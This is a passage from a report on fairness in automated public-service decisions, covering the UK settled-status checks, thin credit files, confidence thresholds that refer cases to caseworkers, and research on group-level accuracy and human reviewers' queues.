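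Applicants get a certificate that protects their rights while they wait, but the authority found that delays still caused stress and practical difficulties with work and travel. Repeated requests for the same papers are probably the easiest of these problems to fix. They affect people with little data on file most, because others never have to send papers.

### Thirty months out of sixty

The Home Office has since relaxed the residence requirement. Someone with pre-settled status now needs to have lived in the UK for any 30 of the last 60 months. Since 9 April 2026 the automated check has used the same threshold. If it finds tax and benefit records for 30 of the last 60 months, and the criminal checks are clear, the person gets settled status without applying.

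The table compares the old and new checks for three people who have lived in Britain for the whole five years.

| Recorded months in each year | Total | Old check | New check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 (every other month) | 30 | Pass | Pass |
| 12, 12, 6, 0, 0 | 30 | Fail | Pass |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | Fail | Fail |

The change helps people whose recorded months are close together, such as a woman who worked for two and a half years and then stayed at home with a child. It doesn't help someone with a few recorded months every year. The third person in the table has lived in Britain for 60 months, twice as long as the law requires, but the records prove only 25. She can still apply and send documents for the five more months she needs.

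The automatic process also excludes some people regardless of their records, including children, family members from outside Europe and people who later obtained another immigration status. It had upgraded 115,770 people by 30 June 2026, according to *Automatic upgrades to settled status*, a guide by the3million, a campaign group for EU citizens in Britain. An estimated 1.4 million people held pre-settled status at the end of 2025.

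Those who fail the check get a five-year extension of pre-settled status. The Home Office (2026) told the3million in a letter that software then compares their cases with travel records and ranks them by time spent abroad. Caseworkers start at the two ends of the list. They can grant settled status to people with the shortest absences, and they consider removing status from people with the longest. A case that no caseworker reaches within six weeks drops off the list.

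the3million's *EUSS automation* guide tells people in the middle of the list to expect no further contact. For them, referral to the human route does not lead to a decision by a human. They keep their provisional status, and unless they apply themselves, the same check runs again before it next expires. A referral rate would count these people as sent to a caseworker, so an office should also report how many referred cases a caseworker actually decides.

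### Thin credit files

Lenders face the same problem with people who have borrowed little. A credit score estimates the chance that someone will fail to repay, and a short history makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk is below 5%, and two applicants both have a true risk of 3%. The estimate for the one with a long history might fall between 2% and 4%, so she gets the loan. The estimate for the one with a short history might fall between 1% and 8%, so he may be refused even though he is just as safe. This can happen even if scores are right on average for both groups. Because of noisy estimates, some risky borrowers also get loans they cannot repay.

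The main study is *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), by the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson. They linked the anonymised credit files of about 50 million US consumers to data on their backgrounds and mortgages. Credit scores were between 5% and 10% less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers than for others. Most of the difference came from how little data their files held, and little of it from how the scoring model was fitted. A lender therefore can't expect to solve the problem by running a better algorithm on the same data.

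Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for everyone. The gap in approval rates between disadvantaged and other applicants shrank by about half. They had to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, partly from those applicants' records on other debts such as car loans, so the exact figure is uncertain.

A loan officer can reduce the noise by looking at rent receipts and bank statements, but that takes time. If a bank expects to earn 60 dollars on a small loan and a manual review costs 50, it may refuse anyone the software can't score. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Marco Di Maggio, Dimuthu Ratnadiwakara and Don Carmichael studied an online lender that added other kinds of data to its scoring model. They estimated that a traditional model would have rejected considerably more applicants. The people who gained most had low credit scores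 and short credit histories but were unlikely to default. The data came from a single lender, so the results may not apply to other lenders or applicants.

### Does the gap sustain itself?

A lack of credit data can easily perpetuate itself, because people without a repayment history struggle to get the loan they would need to build one. A loan officer can break this cycle by approving them, but only if the lender reports the repayments to a credit bureau. If the officer refuses, lenders don't learn whether the person would have repaid. Lenders can learn about such people by approving a small random share of those they would normally refuse, and accepting some losses.

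A public office can break the circle more easily, because its caseworkers already verify facts as part of their job. Suppose 400 of the 900 people in group B whom caseworkers reviewed come back next year to renew. The software might settle 250 of these renewals if the caseworkers recorded what they verified in a form it can read. If that information is only in scanned letters and free-text notes, all 400 people have to rejoin the queue and find the same papers again.

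The British scheme contains an example of each. When passport staff check whether a parent would have qualified for settled status, they must not ask about blank periods in the five years before the Home Office granted it. A colleague has already examined those years, so staff rely on that earlier human decision instead of the missing evidence. But the automatic upgrades start from tax and benefit records each time. An unpaid carer who gets a five-year extension this year will probably have the same gaps in their records at the next check, because holding pre-settled status adds nothing to those records.

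Offices can also train the model on caseworkers' decisions, which helps new applicants who resemble earlier ones. Like other training data, these decisions help with novel cases but not with ambiguous ones, where the form lacks the deciding fact. But if caseworkers have been too harsh on people with thin files, a model trained on their decisions will be too harsh as well. It is safer to train on facts that later proved correct and on decisions that survived an appeal or a second review.

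### What each remedy costs

Checking more sources requires the least from the applicant. Official records are also hard to forge, though a thief who has someone's details may be able to impersonate them. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, which good design can limit. Under its *Process Level Memorandum of Understanding (PMoU)* (2019) with the tax authority, the Home Office uses the raw tax data only for the calculation. It then records a yes or no for each month and keeps that record for ten years.

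But a new source can also be used against the people it was meant to help. The travel records that let a caseworker grant settled status to someone without payslips also help the department find people whose status it might remove. Anyone it contacts has 28 days to respond but can ask for more time. In another letter, the Home Office (2026) confirmed that it asks them for evidence covering a full five years. A caseworker checks each case, people can appeal, and the department is starting with those who appear to have left long ago. Even so, someone with few records finds such a letter harder to answer than someone with many. An office that adds a source should decide beforehand whether it may be used against people, and tell them.

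Accepting other evidence helps people who have few official records, but it is slow. Documents are also easier to fake than tax records, so passport staff must ask for proof of payment along with an invoice or a tenancy agreement. Asking for documents also reduces applicants' privacy. The caseworker sees only a row of ticks for someone with a full tax record, while someone without one may have to hand over bank statements that list everything they bought. A letter about a single doctor's appointment counts for only one month, so a person with 25 recorded months might need five such letters. An office can limit the burden by asking only for the missing months and accepting the least revealing document that covers them.

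Lowering the bar needs no new data and takes away no one's privacy. If the British check required only 25 recorded months, the woman with five a year would pass. So would a seasonal worker who came for five months each summer and lived abroad the rest of the year, because their records are identical. How much this matters depends on how many people of each kind there are. An office could find out by asking a random 200 people with 25 to 29 recorded months for documents. If 190 qualify, the lower bar would wrongly admit about 5% of the people it adds, and the office can weigh that against the work of reviewing everyone.

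The last option is to grant something provisionally and check later. Pre-settled status does this, and an applicant should usually need only one document from the last six months to get it. Juverdeanu and Yong point out that it is a lesser status, since holders can get social assistance only if they show a further right to reside. It could also expire. In 2022 the High Court ruled that people could not lose their rights just for failing to apply a second time, so the Home Office now extends the status automatically.

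A benefits office that grants a claim provisionally can lose to fraud only what it pays out before the check is complete. Suppose the benefit is 800 euros a month, a review takes 30 days, and 5% of the 900 referred people in group B turn out not to qualify. The office would pay 36,000 euros to those 45 people and might recover some of it. The other 855 would have money for rent and food during the month they now spend waiting.

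## Choose a confidence threshold and check it group by group

At the example office, better evidence about people with short records would narrow the gap in referral rates. But the office's confidence threshold can create a second gap, in how often the machine is right about the people it doesn't refer, and referral rates don't show it.

### One threshold, two gaps

Suppose the office first lets the machine settle every application and then introduces the threshold of 0.90.

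| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Right with no threshold | 7,200 (90%) | 1,400 (70%) | 8,600 (86%) |
| Kept by the machine at 0.90 | 6,800 | 1,100 | 7,900 |
| Right among those kept | 6,640 (97.6%) | 730 (66.4%) | 7,370 (93.3%) |
| Wrong among those kept | 160 | 370 | 530 |

Accuracy on the cases the machine keeps rises from 86% to 93.3% overall. The threshold works for group A, but in group B accuracy falls from 70% to 66.4%. Group B now accounts for 14% of the automated decisions but 70% of the wrong ones.

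The problem is that in group B, the machine refers cases it handles better than the ones it keeps. Out of every 1,000 people in that group, 450 go to a caseworker, and the machine would have decided 335 of those cases (74%) correctly. In group A, it would have decided only 47% of the referred cases correctly, as one would hope.

Group B still gains from the threshold, because caseworkers correct some of the machine's mistakes. If a caseworker is right 95% of the time, the office now gets about 793 of every 1,000 group B cases right, up from 700. But it would do better to choose the 450 cases it sends to caseworkers at random. The machine would then get 385 of the other 550 right, and the total would be about 813. In group A, the threshold does much better than random selection, with 973 cases right instead of 908.

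### How confident errors survive

The finding that a confidence threshold can widen accuracy gaps between groups goes back to Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They explain it using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when its answer is wrong. For a yes/no decision, they measure confidence as ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives its answer. A probability of 0.50 gives a confidence of 0, and a probability of 0.90 gives 1.10.

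A threshold of 0.90 therefore refers every case with a margin between −1.10 and 1.10. For each 1,000 applicants at the example office, the margins fall as follows:

| | Below −1.10 (confident and wrong) | In between (referred) | 1.10 or above (confident and right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 150 | 830 |
| Group B | 185 | 450 | 365 |

Accuracy on the kept cases is the last column divided by the sum of the first and last columns. Raising the threshold widens the middle band. This improves accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the confident errors than of the confident right answers.

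A model can make many confident errors about one group when it has learned a pattern that holds for most people but not for that group. Suppose applicants in group A who changed address twice in a year were usually ineligible. A model trained mostly on group A may wrongly refuse a recent arrival who also moved twice, with a confidence of 0.97, which is too high for any realistic threshold to send the case to a human.

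Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric margin distributions of a common shape, including the normal curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy if the model is right at least half the time without a threshold, and reduces it otherwise. Group B starts at 70%, so its accuracy would have improved if its distribution were normal. Its accuracy falls because its distribution is lopsided, with a heavy tail of confident errors. An office therefore can't infer from a group's overall accuracy that a threshold will help that group.

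### Five datasets and two imaginary rules

Jones and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on five datasets that contain a misleading cue. They grouped the examples by correct answer and cue, then tracked the group where the model did worst.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Is the person blond? | Gender | Falls |
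| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Is the comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

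Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In CelebA, the worst group was usually blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. The more confident the model was about someone in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. In the X-ray data, this can mean missing patients who need care. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

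A threshold that helps every group can still help some much more than others. When the threshold on MultiNLI cut coverage to half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

To judge how even-handed a threshold is, Jones and colleagues compare it with two imaginary rules that keep the same total number of right and wrong answers. The group-agnostic reference picks them at random from all the model's right and wrong answers, whatever the group. The Robin Hood reference favours the worst group, keeping its right answers first and taking the wrong answers from the best group. No office could run either rule, because both require knowing in advance which answers are right. At the example office they would give these accuracies on kept cases:

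| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual threshold | 97.6% | 66.4% |
| Group-agnostic reference | 95.3% | 84.1% |
| Robin Hood reference | 93.3% | 93.3% |

In the experiments, real thresholds did substantially worse than the group-agnostic reference for the worst group. Matching the reference is hard because a rising threshold first removes cases where the model's answer is close to a coin toss. The reference removes errors in proportion to each group's error rate, and group B's error rate is three times group A's. So unless these near coin tosses are at least three times as common in group B as in group A, the threshold does worse than the reference for group B from the start.

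These results show that a threshold can harm a group, but not how often it does. Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier research had found models relying on the misleading cue, and the models they used are now old. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) studied models that predict a number. On insurance data, a standard method's errors for the minority group grew as coverage fell, but on crime data, errors tended to shrink for both groups.

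### Two examples from schools

Referral rates can be equal for one way of grouping people and unequal for another. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, tested three models that predict whether a pupil on Eedi, an online maths platform, will answer the next question correctly. They set aside the least certain 20% of predictions for a teacher. The referral rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. But it was higher for older pupils, at 22–29% in school Years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in Years 5 to 8.

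Mitton and colleagues think the rise most likely reflects harder questions for older pupils, and don't consider it unfair. That seems reasonable, though teachers of older classes would still get more referrals. I'd be more cautious about the finding that the weakest quarter of pupils had the lowest referral rate, at 16–17%. It shows that the models don't simply pass weak pupils to a teacher. But a model can also predict failure with high confidence, and Mitton and colleagues warn that such predictions could harm particular pupils. They compared referral rates across pupil groups, but not accuracy on the predictions the models keep, so their comparison would miss a group like the example office's group B.

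Texas uses a confidence threshold when scoring school tests. In spring 2024 its software scored 9.69 million written answers in the state's reading and language arts tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. People rescored 28.2% of the answers, and the human score was final. The state sent people about 10% of all answers at random, 2% because the answers were unusual in some way, and 16% because the software had low confidence.

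Confidence is an estimate of how likely the software's score is to match the final human score. The state set the threshold at the lowest 10%, but it ran two versions of the software, one trained before the test and one retrained on the new answers. Low confidence from either version triggered a referral, so the referral rate was 16% rather than 10%. The rate also varied by question, from 12.0% to 24.3%. An office that fixes a threshold in advance should likewise expect its referral rate to differ from the threshold and to vary across its caseload.

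The threshold did pick out difficult answers. On short-answer questions, the software matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample but only 72.5% on low-confidence answers. Human scorers also agreed with each other less often on low-confidence answers (78.9%) than in the random sample (84.8%).

The Texas Education Agency also compared student groups in the random sample. On one-point questions, the software matched human scores between 95.4% and 95.8% of the time for every group the agency checked, including Black, Latino and White students, poorer students and those still learning English. This is reassuring because a threshold is less likely to widen gaps when a model starts out equally accurate for everyone. But the comparison covers all answers, not just those above the threshold, and the agency's tables do not break down referral rates by student group. The agency could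 calculate each group's match rate above the threshold and its referral rate from data it already holds.

An audit of the threshold would also miss answers that a fixed rule scores before the threshold applies. The Texas software gives a zero, with no human check, to answers of more than 30 characters written mainly in Spanish and to essays of eight words or fewer. The eight-word rule applied to 9.6% of third-grade essays but 3.0% of seventh-grade ones.

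In December 2025, the Texas Education Agency began automatically rescoring essays, regardless of confidence, when a student is within one point of the next performance level. A benefits office could likewise send a caseworker any application that misses the income limit by a few euros, since a small mistake there changes the outcome. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores went up. That isn't an error rate, because a school district will presumably ask for rescores where it expects to gain.

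### Measure both gaps on a random sample

An office can calculate referral rates from its own logs, but it can't learn how accurate the automated decisions are unless someone checks them. It should copy the Texas practice of sending human reviewers a random share of cases regardless of confidence, without showing them the machine's answer.

The sample should contain enough people from each group. A random sample of 500 of the example office's automated decisions would include only about 70 from group B. Drawing 400 from each group is better, and would put group B's accuracy at 66%, give or take 5 percentage points. With only 50 cases from group B, the margin would be 13 points, too wide to tell 66% from 75%.

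Someone should also read the most confident errors before blaming the model. Jones and colleagues investigated an odd drop in accuracy in two MultiNLI groups by inspecting the 20 most confident examples, and found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset. In a benefits office, an apparent model error may likewise be a caseworker's mistake.

The next check is whether higher confidence means higher accuracy in every group. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising a threshold never lowers accuracy if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone and recommends looking for one before launch, on cases the model did not train on. At the example office, the check looks like this:

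| | Accuracy below 0.90 | Accuracy at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 47% | 97.6% |
| Group B | 74% | 66.4% |
| All | 59% | 93.3% |

The office passes the check overall but fails it for group B, so it has to run the check separately for each group. In practice it should use more than two bands.

Doku also found that the right measure of confidence depends on why the model is uncertain. On film ratings, the number of ratings on file worked well when the uncertainty came from a lack of data. When it came from change over time, using that number produced as many reversals as abstaining at random. Disagreement between several models and measures of how recent the data were both worked better, though neither removed every reversal. For a benefits office, this means that a ten-year record doesn't justify confidence about someone who lost their job last month.

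A large group's average accuracy can hide differences between the smaller groups within it. Suppose the machine keeps 1,100 group B cases, 600 from young people and 500 from recent arrivals. It gets 500 of the young people's cases right and 230 of the recent arrivals' cases. Its accuracy is then 66.4% for group B as a whole, but 83% for the young people and 46% for the recent arrivals.

Some offices may prefer to let a language model decide when to abstain, but it needs the same checks. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, since superseded, on pairs of equally qualified CVs and allowed them to choose neither candidate. The models did not reliably abstain, and they picked candidates from different demographic groups at different rates, sometimes favouring historically marginalised groups.

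### Recalibrate within each group

If a group fails these checks, the easiest remedy is to correct the model's confidence scores for that group. A model has within-group calibration if its stated confidence matches its accuracy in each group separately. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can be well calibrated across the whole population but not within every group, and that this mismatch can produce different referral rates for different groups.

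Suppose the machine's average confidence on the cases it keeps is 0.93 in both groups, but it is right 97.6% of the time in group A and 66.4% in group B. Its confidence is slightly too low for group A and far too high for group B. Calibration still looks almost perfect when the groups are combined, because overall accuracy is 93.3%.

To recalibrate, the office uses checked cases from each group to fit a separate correction that maps the model's scores to actual accuracy. These corrections can move group B's cases below group A's. But this office's problem is the order within group B, which the corrections do not usually change. A standard correction that is not allowed to reverse the order would give every case in group B a score of about 0.70.

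With calibrated scores, the threshold of 0.90 would send all 2,000 people in group B to a caseworker, and the human queue would grow from 2,100 to 3,200. The accuracy gap would disappear only because the machine would no longer decide any cases in group B. That is safer than letting it decide 1,100 cases with 370 mistakes, but the office would then need a better model or better evidence.

### Retrain for the group with the lowest accuracy

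Standard training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Jones and colleagues also tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average training loss of whichever group is doing worst. If group B's loss is 0.60 and group A's is 0.25, training focuses on reducing group B's loss until another group's loss is higher.

Without a threshold, the resulting models were much closer to equally accurate across groups. When Jones and colleagues applied one, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently on all five datasets, at about the same rate as under the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. This is the study's best evidence for a remedy, and it suggests that an office should deal with unequal accuracy before it sets a threshold.

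The method requires data on each person's group during training, though not when it is used to decide a case. Many offices don't record ethnicity or disability, so they could use it only for groups they can identify, such as people with short records. It also can't supply facts missing from the file.

Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to tell which problem an office has. They split the gap between a real model and an ideal one into five sources: noise in the cases, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, too little data, and changed conditions after launch. An office could estimate these for each group. If most of group B's shortfall is noise, the cases are ambiguous, and the office should ask for documents rather than retrain the model.

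### Equal referral rates or equal accuracy

An office may want both groups to have the same referral rate and the same accuracy on automated decisions. Often it can't have both. Even if a threshold sent only wrong answers to people, the machine could not keep more right answers than it had to begin with. So

accuracy on kept cases ≤ accuracy without a threshold ÷ coverage.

If the example office refers 15% of cases in both groups before any retraining of its model, coverage is 85%, and group B's accuracy can be at most 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or 82.4%. Group A's accuracy is 97.6%. For group B to reach 97.6%, its coverage would have to fall to 0.70 ÷ 0.976, or about 72%. Even with a perfect ranking, the office would have to refer at least 28% of group B's cases, nearly twice group A's rate.

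The office could make the groups equal by lowering the machine's accuracy on group A, but that would help nobody in group B. The only way to get closer to both goals is to raise its accuracy on group B before applying the threshold.

### Decide whether groups need different thresholds

Suppose retraining raises the machine's accuracy on group B to 79% without a threshold, and recalibration makes its scores reliable. For simplicity, group A's results stay as they were. The office can then choose from a menu like this for every 1,000 people in group B:

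| Threshold for group B | Kept | Right | Accuracy on kept cases | Referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 790 | 79.0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 551 | 91.8% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 381 | 95.3% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 250 | 243 | 97.2% | 75% |

The office would need a threshold of 0.95 to bring group B's accuracy close to group A's 97.6%, and it would then refer three quarters of group B. If it lowered the threshold enough to bring group B's referral rate down to 15%, the threshold would be well below 0.80 and the office would accept many more mistakes.

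Mitton and colleagues note that a school wanting the same referral rate in every year group would need separate thresholds. But once the scores are calibrated within each group, there is a good case for using one threshold for everyone. A case at 0.90 carries a 10% risk of error whichever group it comes from, and the basic rule for abstaining depends only on that risk and on the costs. With the threshold at 0.90, group B's accuracy on kept cases is still 2.3 points below group A's. This is because more of group A's cases lie far above the threshold, not because the rule is laxer for group B.

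A different threshold for one group makes sense if the costs differ between groups. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 spares 200 people in every 1,000 a wait for a caseworker, and the machine gets 30 of those 200 wrong. At the office's earlier prices, and if caseworkers make no mistakes, the errors cost 15,000 euros and the office saves 10,000 euros in staff time. So the change is worthwhile if the wait costs each of those 200 people more than 25 euros. But someone in group A with a score of 0.85 would still have to wait. If waiting costs both groups the same, the office should lower the threshold for everyone.

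Separate thresholds also raise questions of discrimination law if the groups reflect a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. An office that uses them anyway should choose each threshold using one set of checked cases and test it on another, because a threshold chosen to perform well on 400 cases will usually do a little worse on the next 400.

### Methods that build fairness into the threshold

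Some methods combine these steps. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (Rava, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes one that limits the share of errors among automated decisions and equalises it across groups. The office picks a limit, say 5%. The method converts each model score into an "R-value", roughly the error rate the office would have to accept in that group to let the machine decide the case. The machine then decides only the cases with an R-value of 5% or less.

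With the example office's original model, the machine could keep its current 850 cases per 1,000 in group A, where the error rate is 2.4%, but not its current 550 in group B, where the error rate is 34%. Rava and colleagues prove that the error limit holds even with a small number of checked cases, which matters for a small group. But the method controls errors, not referrals, so almost all group B cases may go to humans.

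*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* sets a more modest goal, that no group's errors should grow as the machine keeps fewer cases. On the insurance data, its method held the minority group's error roughly flat as the machine kept fewer cases. That would be an improvement for an office whose threshold makes one group worse off.

Very small groups are harder, because a model has little data on them and is rarely confident. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for checking only broad groups and for abstaining too readily on small ones. Its own method also uses evidence from the larger groups that a small group belongs to. If the office has seen only 12 young recent arrivals who are self-employed, the method would also draw on what it knows about young people, recent arrivals and the self-employed. It abstains only where the evidence rules out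 every consistent answer. This could spare small groups many referrals, but if the small group differs from the larger ones, the 12 applicants would get the kind of confident error that makes thresholds unsafe for group B, and 12 cases are too few for the office to notice.

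## Check the human reviewers and their queue

A better threshold improves only the decisions the machine makes. At the example office, caseworkers decide 45% of group B's applications, and a wrongful refusal does the same harm whether it comes from a caseworker or the machine. The office should therefore count mistakes by both, using the whole-system error, which is the share of all applications that end in a wrong decision.

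If caseworkers get 95% of referred cases right, the original model and threshold give these totals:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Mistakes by the machine | 160 | 370 |
| Mistakes by caseworkers | 60 | 45 |
| All mistakes | 220 | 415 |
| Whole-system error | 2.75% | 20.75% |

Mozannar and colleagues turn this measure into a fairness constraint on the routing rule:

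P(final decision wrong | group A) = P(final decision wrong | group B).

The constraint allows referral rates and model accuracy to differ between groups. A group for which the model is less accurate can still have the same total error as other groups if more of its cases go to people who judge them accurately.

The example office can't meet the constraint just by helping group B. Even if caseworkers decided all 2,000 of that group's applications, they would get 5% wrong, which is more than group A's 2.75%. Exact equality would require extra mistakes in group A. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) instead allows a gap up to a chosen limit, which is more sensible. With the retrained model and a threshold of 0.90 for everyone, group B's whole-system error falls to 4.9%, about 2 percentage points above group A's.

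Two groups can also have the same error rate but different kinds of error. If both have a 5% error rate, but group A's errors are mostly wrongful payments and group B's are mostly wrongful refusals, group B is worse off. The office should repeat the comparison for applicants who are entitled to the benefit.

### A fair machine and fair caseworkers can be unfair together

Charusaie and Samadi also point out that a system can be unfair even if the model and the human are each fair. Suppose half of each group is employed and half self-employed, and the office sends the self-employed to caseworkers. The error rates might be:

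| | Machine, employed | Machine, self-employed | Caseworkers, employed | Caseworkers, self-employed | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Group B | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

If the machine decided every application, it would get 10% wrong in each group, and so would the caseworkers. An audit of either one alone would find no inequality. But under this rule, every case in group A goes to whichever of the two is better at it, and every case in group B goes to whichever is worse. The numbers are extreme, but smaller differences have the same effect.

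The office therefore has to measure caseworkers on the cases they receive. It could ask a second caseworker to decide a sample of referred cases without seeing the first decision. With 400 cases from each group and an error rate near 5%, each group's estimated error rate would be accurate to about 2 percentage points.

### How a lopsided queue affects reviewers

The mix of cases in the queue can change how well people decide them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first looked at which cases three deferral methods send to humans. The methods were selective prediction; Compare Confidence, which also estimates how likely the human is to be wrong; and Realizable Surrogate, by Mozannar and colleagues, which trains the model and the routing rule together.

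The task was to spot pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, on chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training images showed it. Each method referred about 10% of all images to people, including between 38% and 48% of those with pneumothorax. If the condition was as rare in the test images as in training, images showing it would make up only 12% to 16% of the queue. A radiologist would still see it much more often than usual.

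Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class from three other datasets and retrained the system, which again referred 10% of cases. The table gives that class's share of the queue before and after the removal.

| Dataset | Selective prediction | Compare Confidence | Realizable Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies (2 classes) | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% | 51% → 90% |
| Tweets (3 classes) | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% | 47% → 93% |
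| Everyday photos (10 classes) | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% | 6% → 30% |

A kind of case that the model rarely saw in training can therefore fill most of the queue.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how this affects reviewers. They recruited 300 people online and kept the results of the 226 who stayed on the task. Each person sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth galaxies, which fade gradually from the centre, and non-smooth galaxies, which have features such as spiral arms. Participants knew that an AI model had passed the images on, but not how many of each kind to expect. They got no feedback on their answers.

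| Queue | People | Right on smooth images | Right on non-smooth images | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 73 | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 72 | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 81 | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the published averages. The lopsided queues shifted people's mistakes onto whichever kind of image was common, and since that kind made up 90% of the queue, overall accuracy fell by about 10 points. People did not get worse at telling galaxies apart, because if both kinds of image count equally, the three groups got about 75%, 74% and 72% right, and the study found no significant difference between them.

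Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is the test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "B" several times in a row start to doubt themselves and switch, because they expect the answers to be mixed. This idea fits the participants' answers in the 90% smooth queue, where they called about 43% of the images non-smooth, although only 10% were.

A further analysis offers weaker support. In the lopsided queues, people who switched answers were more often wrong after a long run of identical answers. But when 90% of images are smooth, most long runs are of "smooth" answers, so the switch is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. The same pattern could appear if people made mistakes at a steady rate and ignored runs. Pesenti and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory and its evidence inconclusive.

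Research on airport security and breast cancer screening has found the opposite problem: people tend to miss things they rarely see. Professional screeners know that most bags are harmless, while the galaxy sorters didn't know what to expect. An experienced caseworker may be more like the screeners. An office with a lopsided queue should check both its approvals and its refusals, because it can't tell in advance which will contain more mistakes.

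### Human accuracy depends on the routing rule

The experiment was short and the participants were not experts, but it casts doubt on an assumption behind most routing rules, that a reviewer's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on the other cases in the queue. Suppose caseworkers were right 90% of the time when they decided every kind of application, and the office then refers every case on which the machine is less than 90% sure. If the new queue lowers the caseworkers' accuracy to 80%, the cases on which the machine is between 80% and 90% sure now go to caseworkers who are less accurate than the machine. The office should measure its caseworkers' accuracy again after each change to the threshold.

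Most theory still leaves this out. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour and limits on availability as outside its analysis. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as changing with workload, and its method can return cases to the machine as the reviewer tires. Its reviewers are simulated, though, and an office using the method would need to know how quickly its own staff tire.

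### Fit the rule to the reviewers' weaknesses

Madras and colleagues began the research on routing rules that compensate for a flawed reviewer. They had trouble getting records of real decisions, so they trained a second model to simulate the human reviewer and gave it one extra fact about each case. One task was to predict whether US defendants would reoffend, and fairness meant similar error rates for Black defendants and others. The other task used health records and compared patients over and under 70.

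In one test, they made the simulated human strongly biased. Learning to defer still gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a rule that ignored the human, partly because it referred the two groups at different rates. In another, they reversed 30% of the human's decisions about one subgroup, either younger defendants or male patients. The trained rule referred fewer cases from that subgroup and more from the others. The best pairings of model and simulated human were more accurate than either alone, and the most accurate pairings also did best for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy.

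So equal referral rates can be the less fair choice. If the example office's caseworkers were right on only 75% of group B's cases, a human decision would cost 50 euros in time and 125 in expected errors. The threshold for group B would then be 1 − 175/500 = 0.65, compared with 0.85 for a group on which they are right 95% of the time. Lowering the threshold works only if the machine's confidence is reliable for group B. The office should also find out why its caseworkers make so many errors on these cases, since sending them fewer doesn't fix the cause.

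Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, object that Madras and colleagues' method needs each person's group to decide a case. Their own system uses that information only in training. It trains a separate model for each patient group, and another component uses the image to choose among these models and a clinician. In tests on several medical image datasets, with limits on clinicians' workload, the system gave better trade-offs than methods that treat fairness and deferral separately.

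Charusaie and Samadi work out the best rule for an office that limits both unfairness and referrals. They prove that finding the best fixed rule can be computationally intractable, so their rule decides some cases at random. Two applicants with identical forms might then take different routes, which would be hard to explain to them.

Most offices also have more than one reviewer. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) train a rule that also chooses which reviewers get a case. They tested it on tweets that might be offensive, using labels from real and simulated crowdworkers. Versions of the rule designed for fairness narrowed the accuracy gap between dialects. But the real crowdworkers had labelled the tweets beforehand instead of working through the queue the rule would have given them, so the test could not detect an effect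 like the one in the galaxy experiment.

### When biased reviewers also supply the answers

These methods learn from cases with known correct answers, but often an office has only its caseworkers' past decisions. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies what happens when the people who receive the referrals also provide the training labels.

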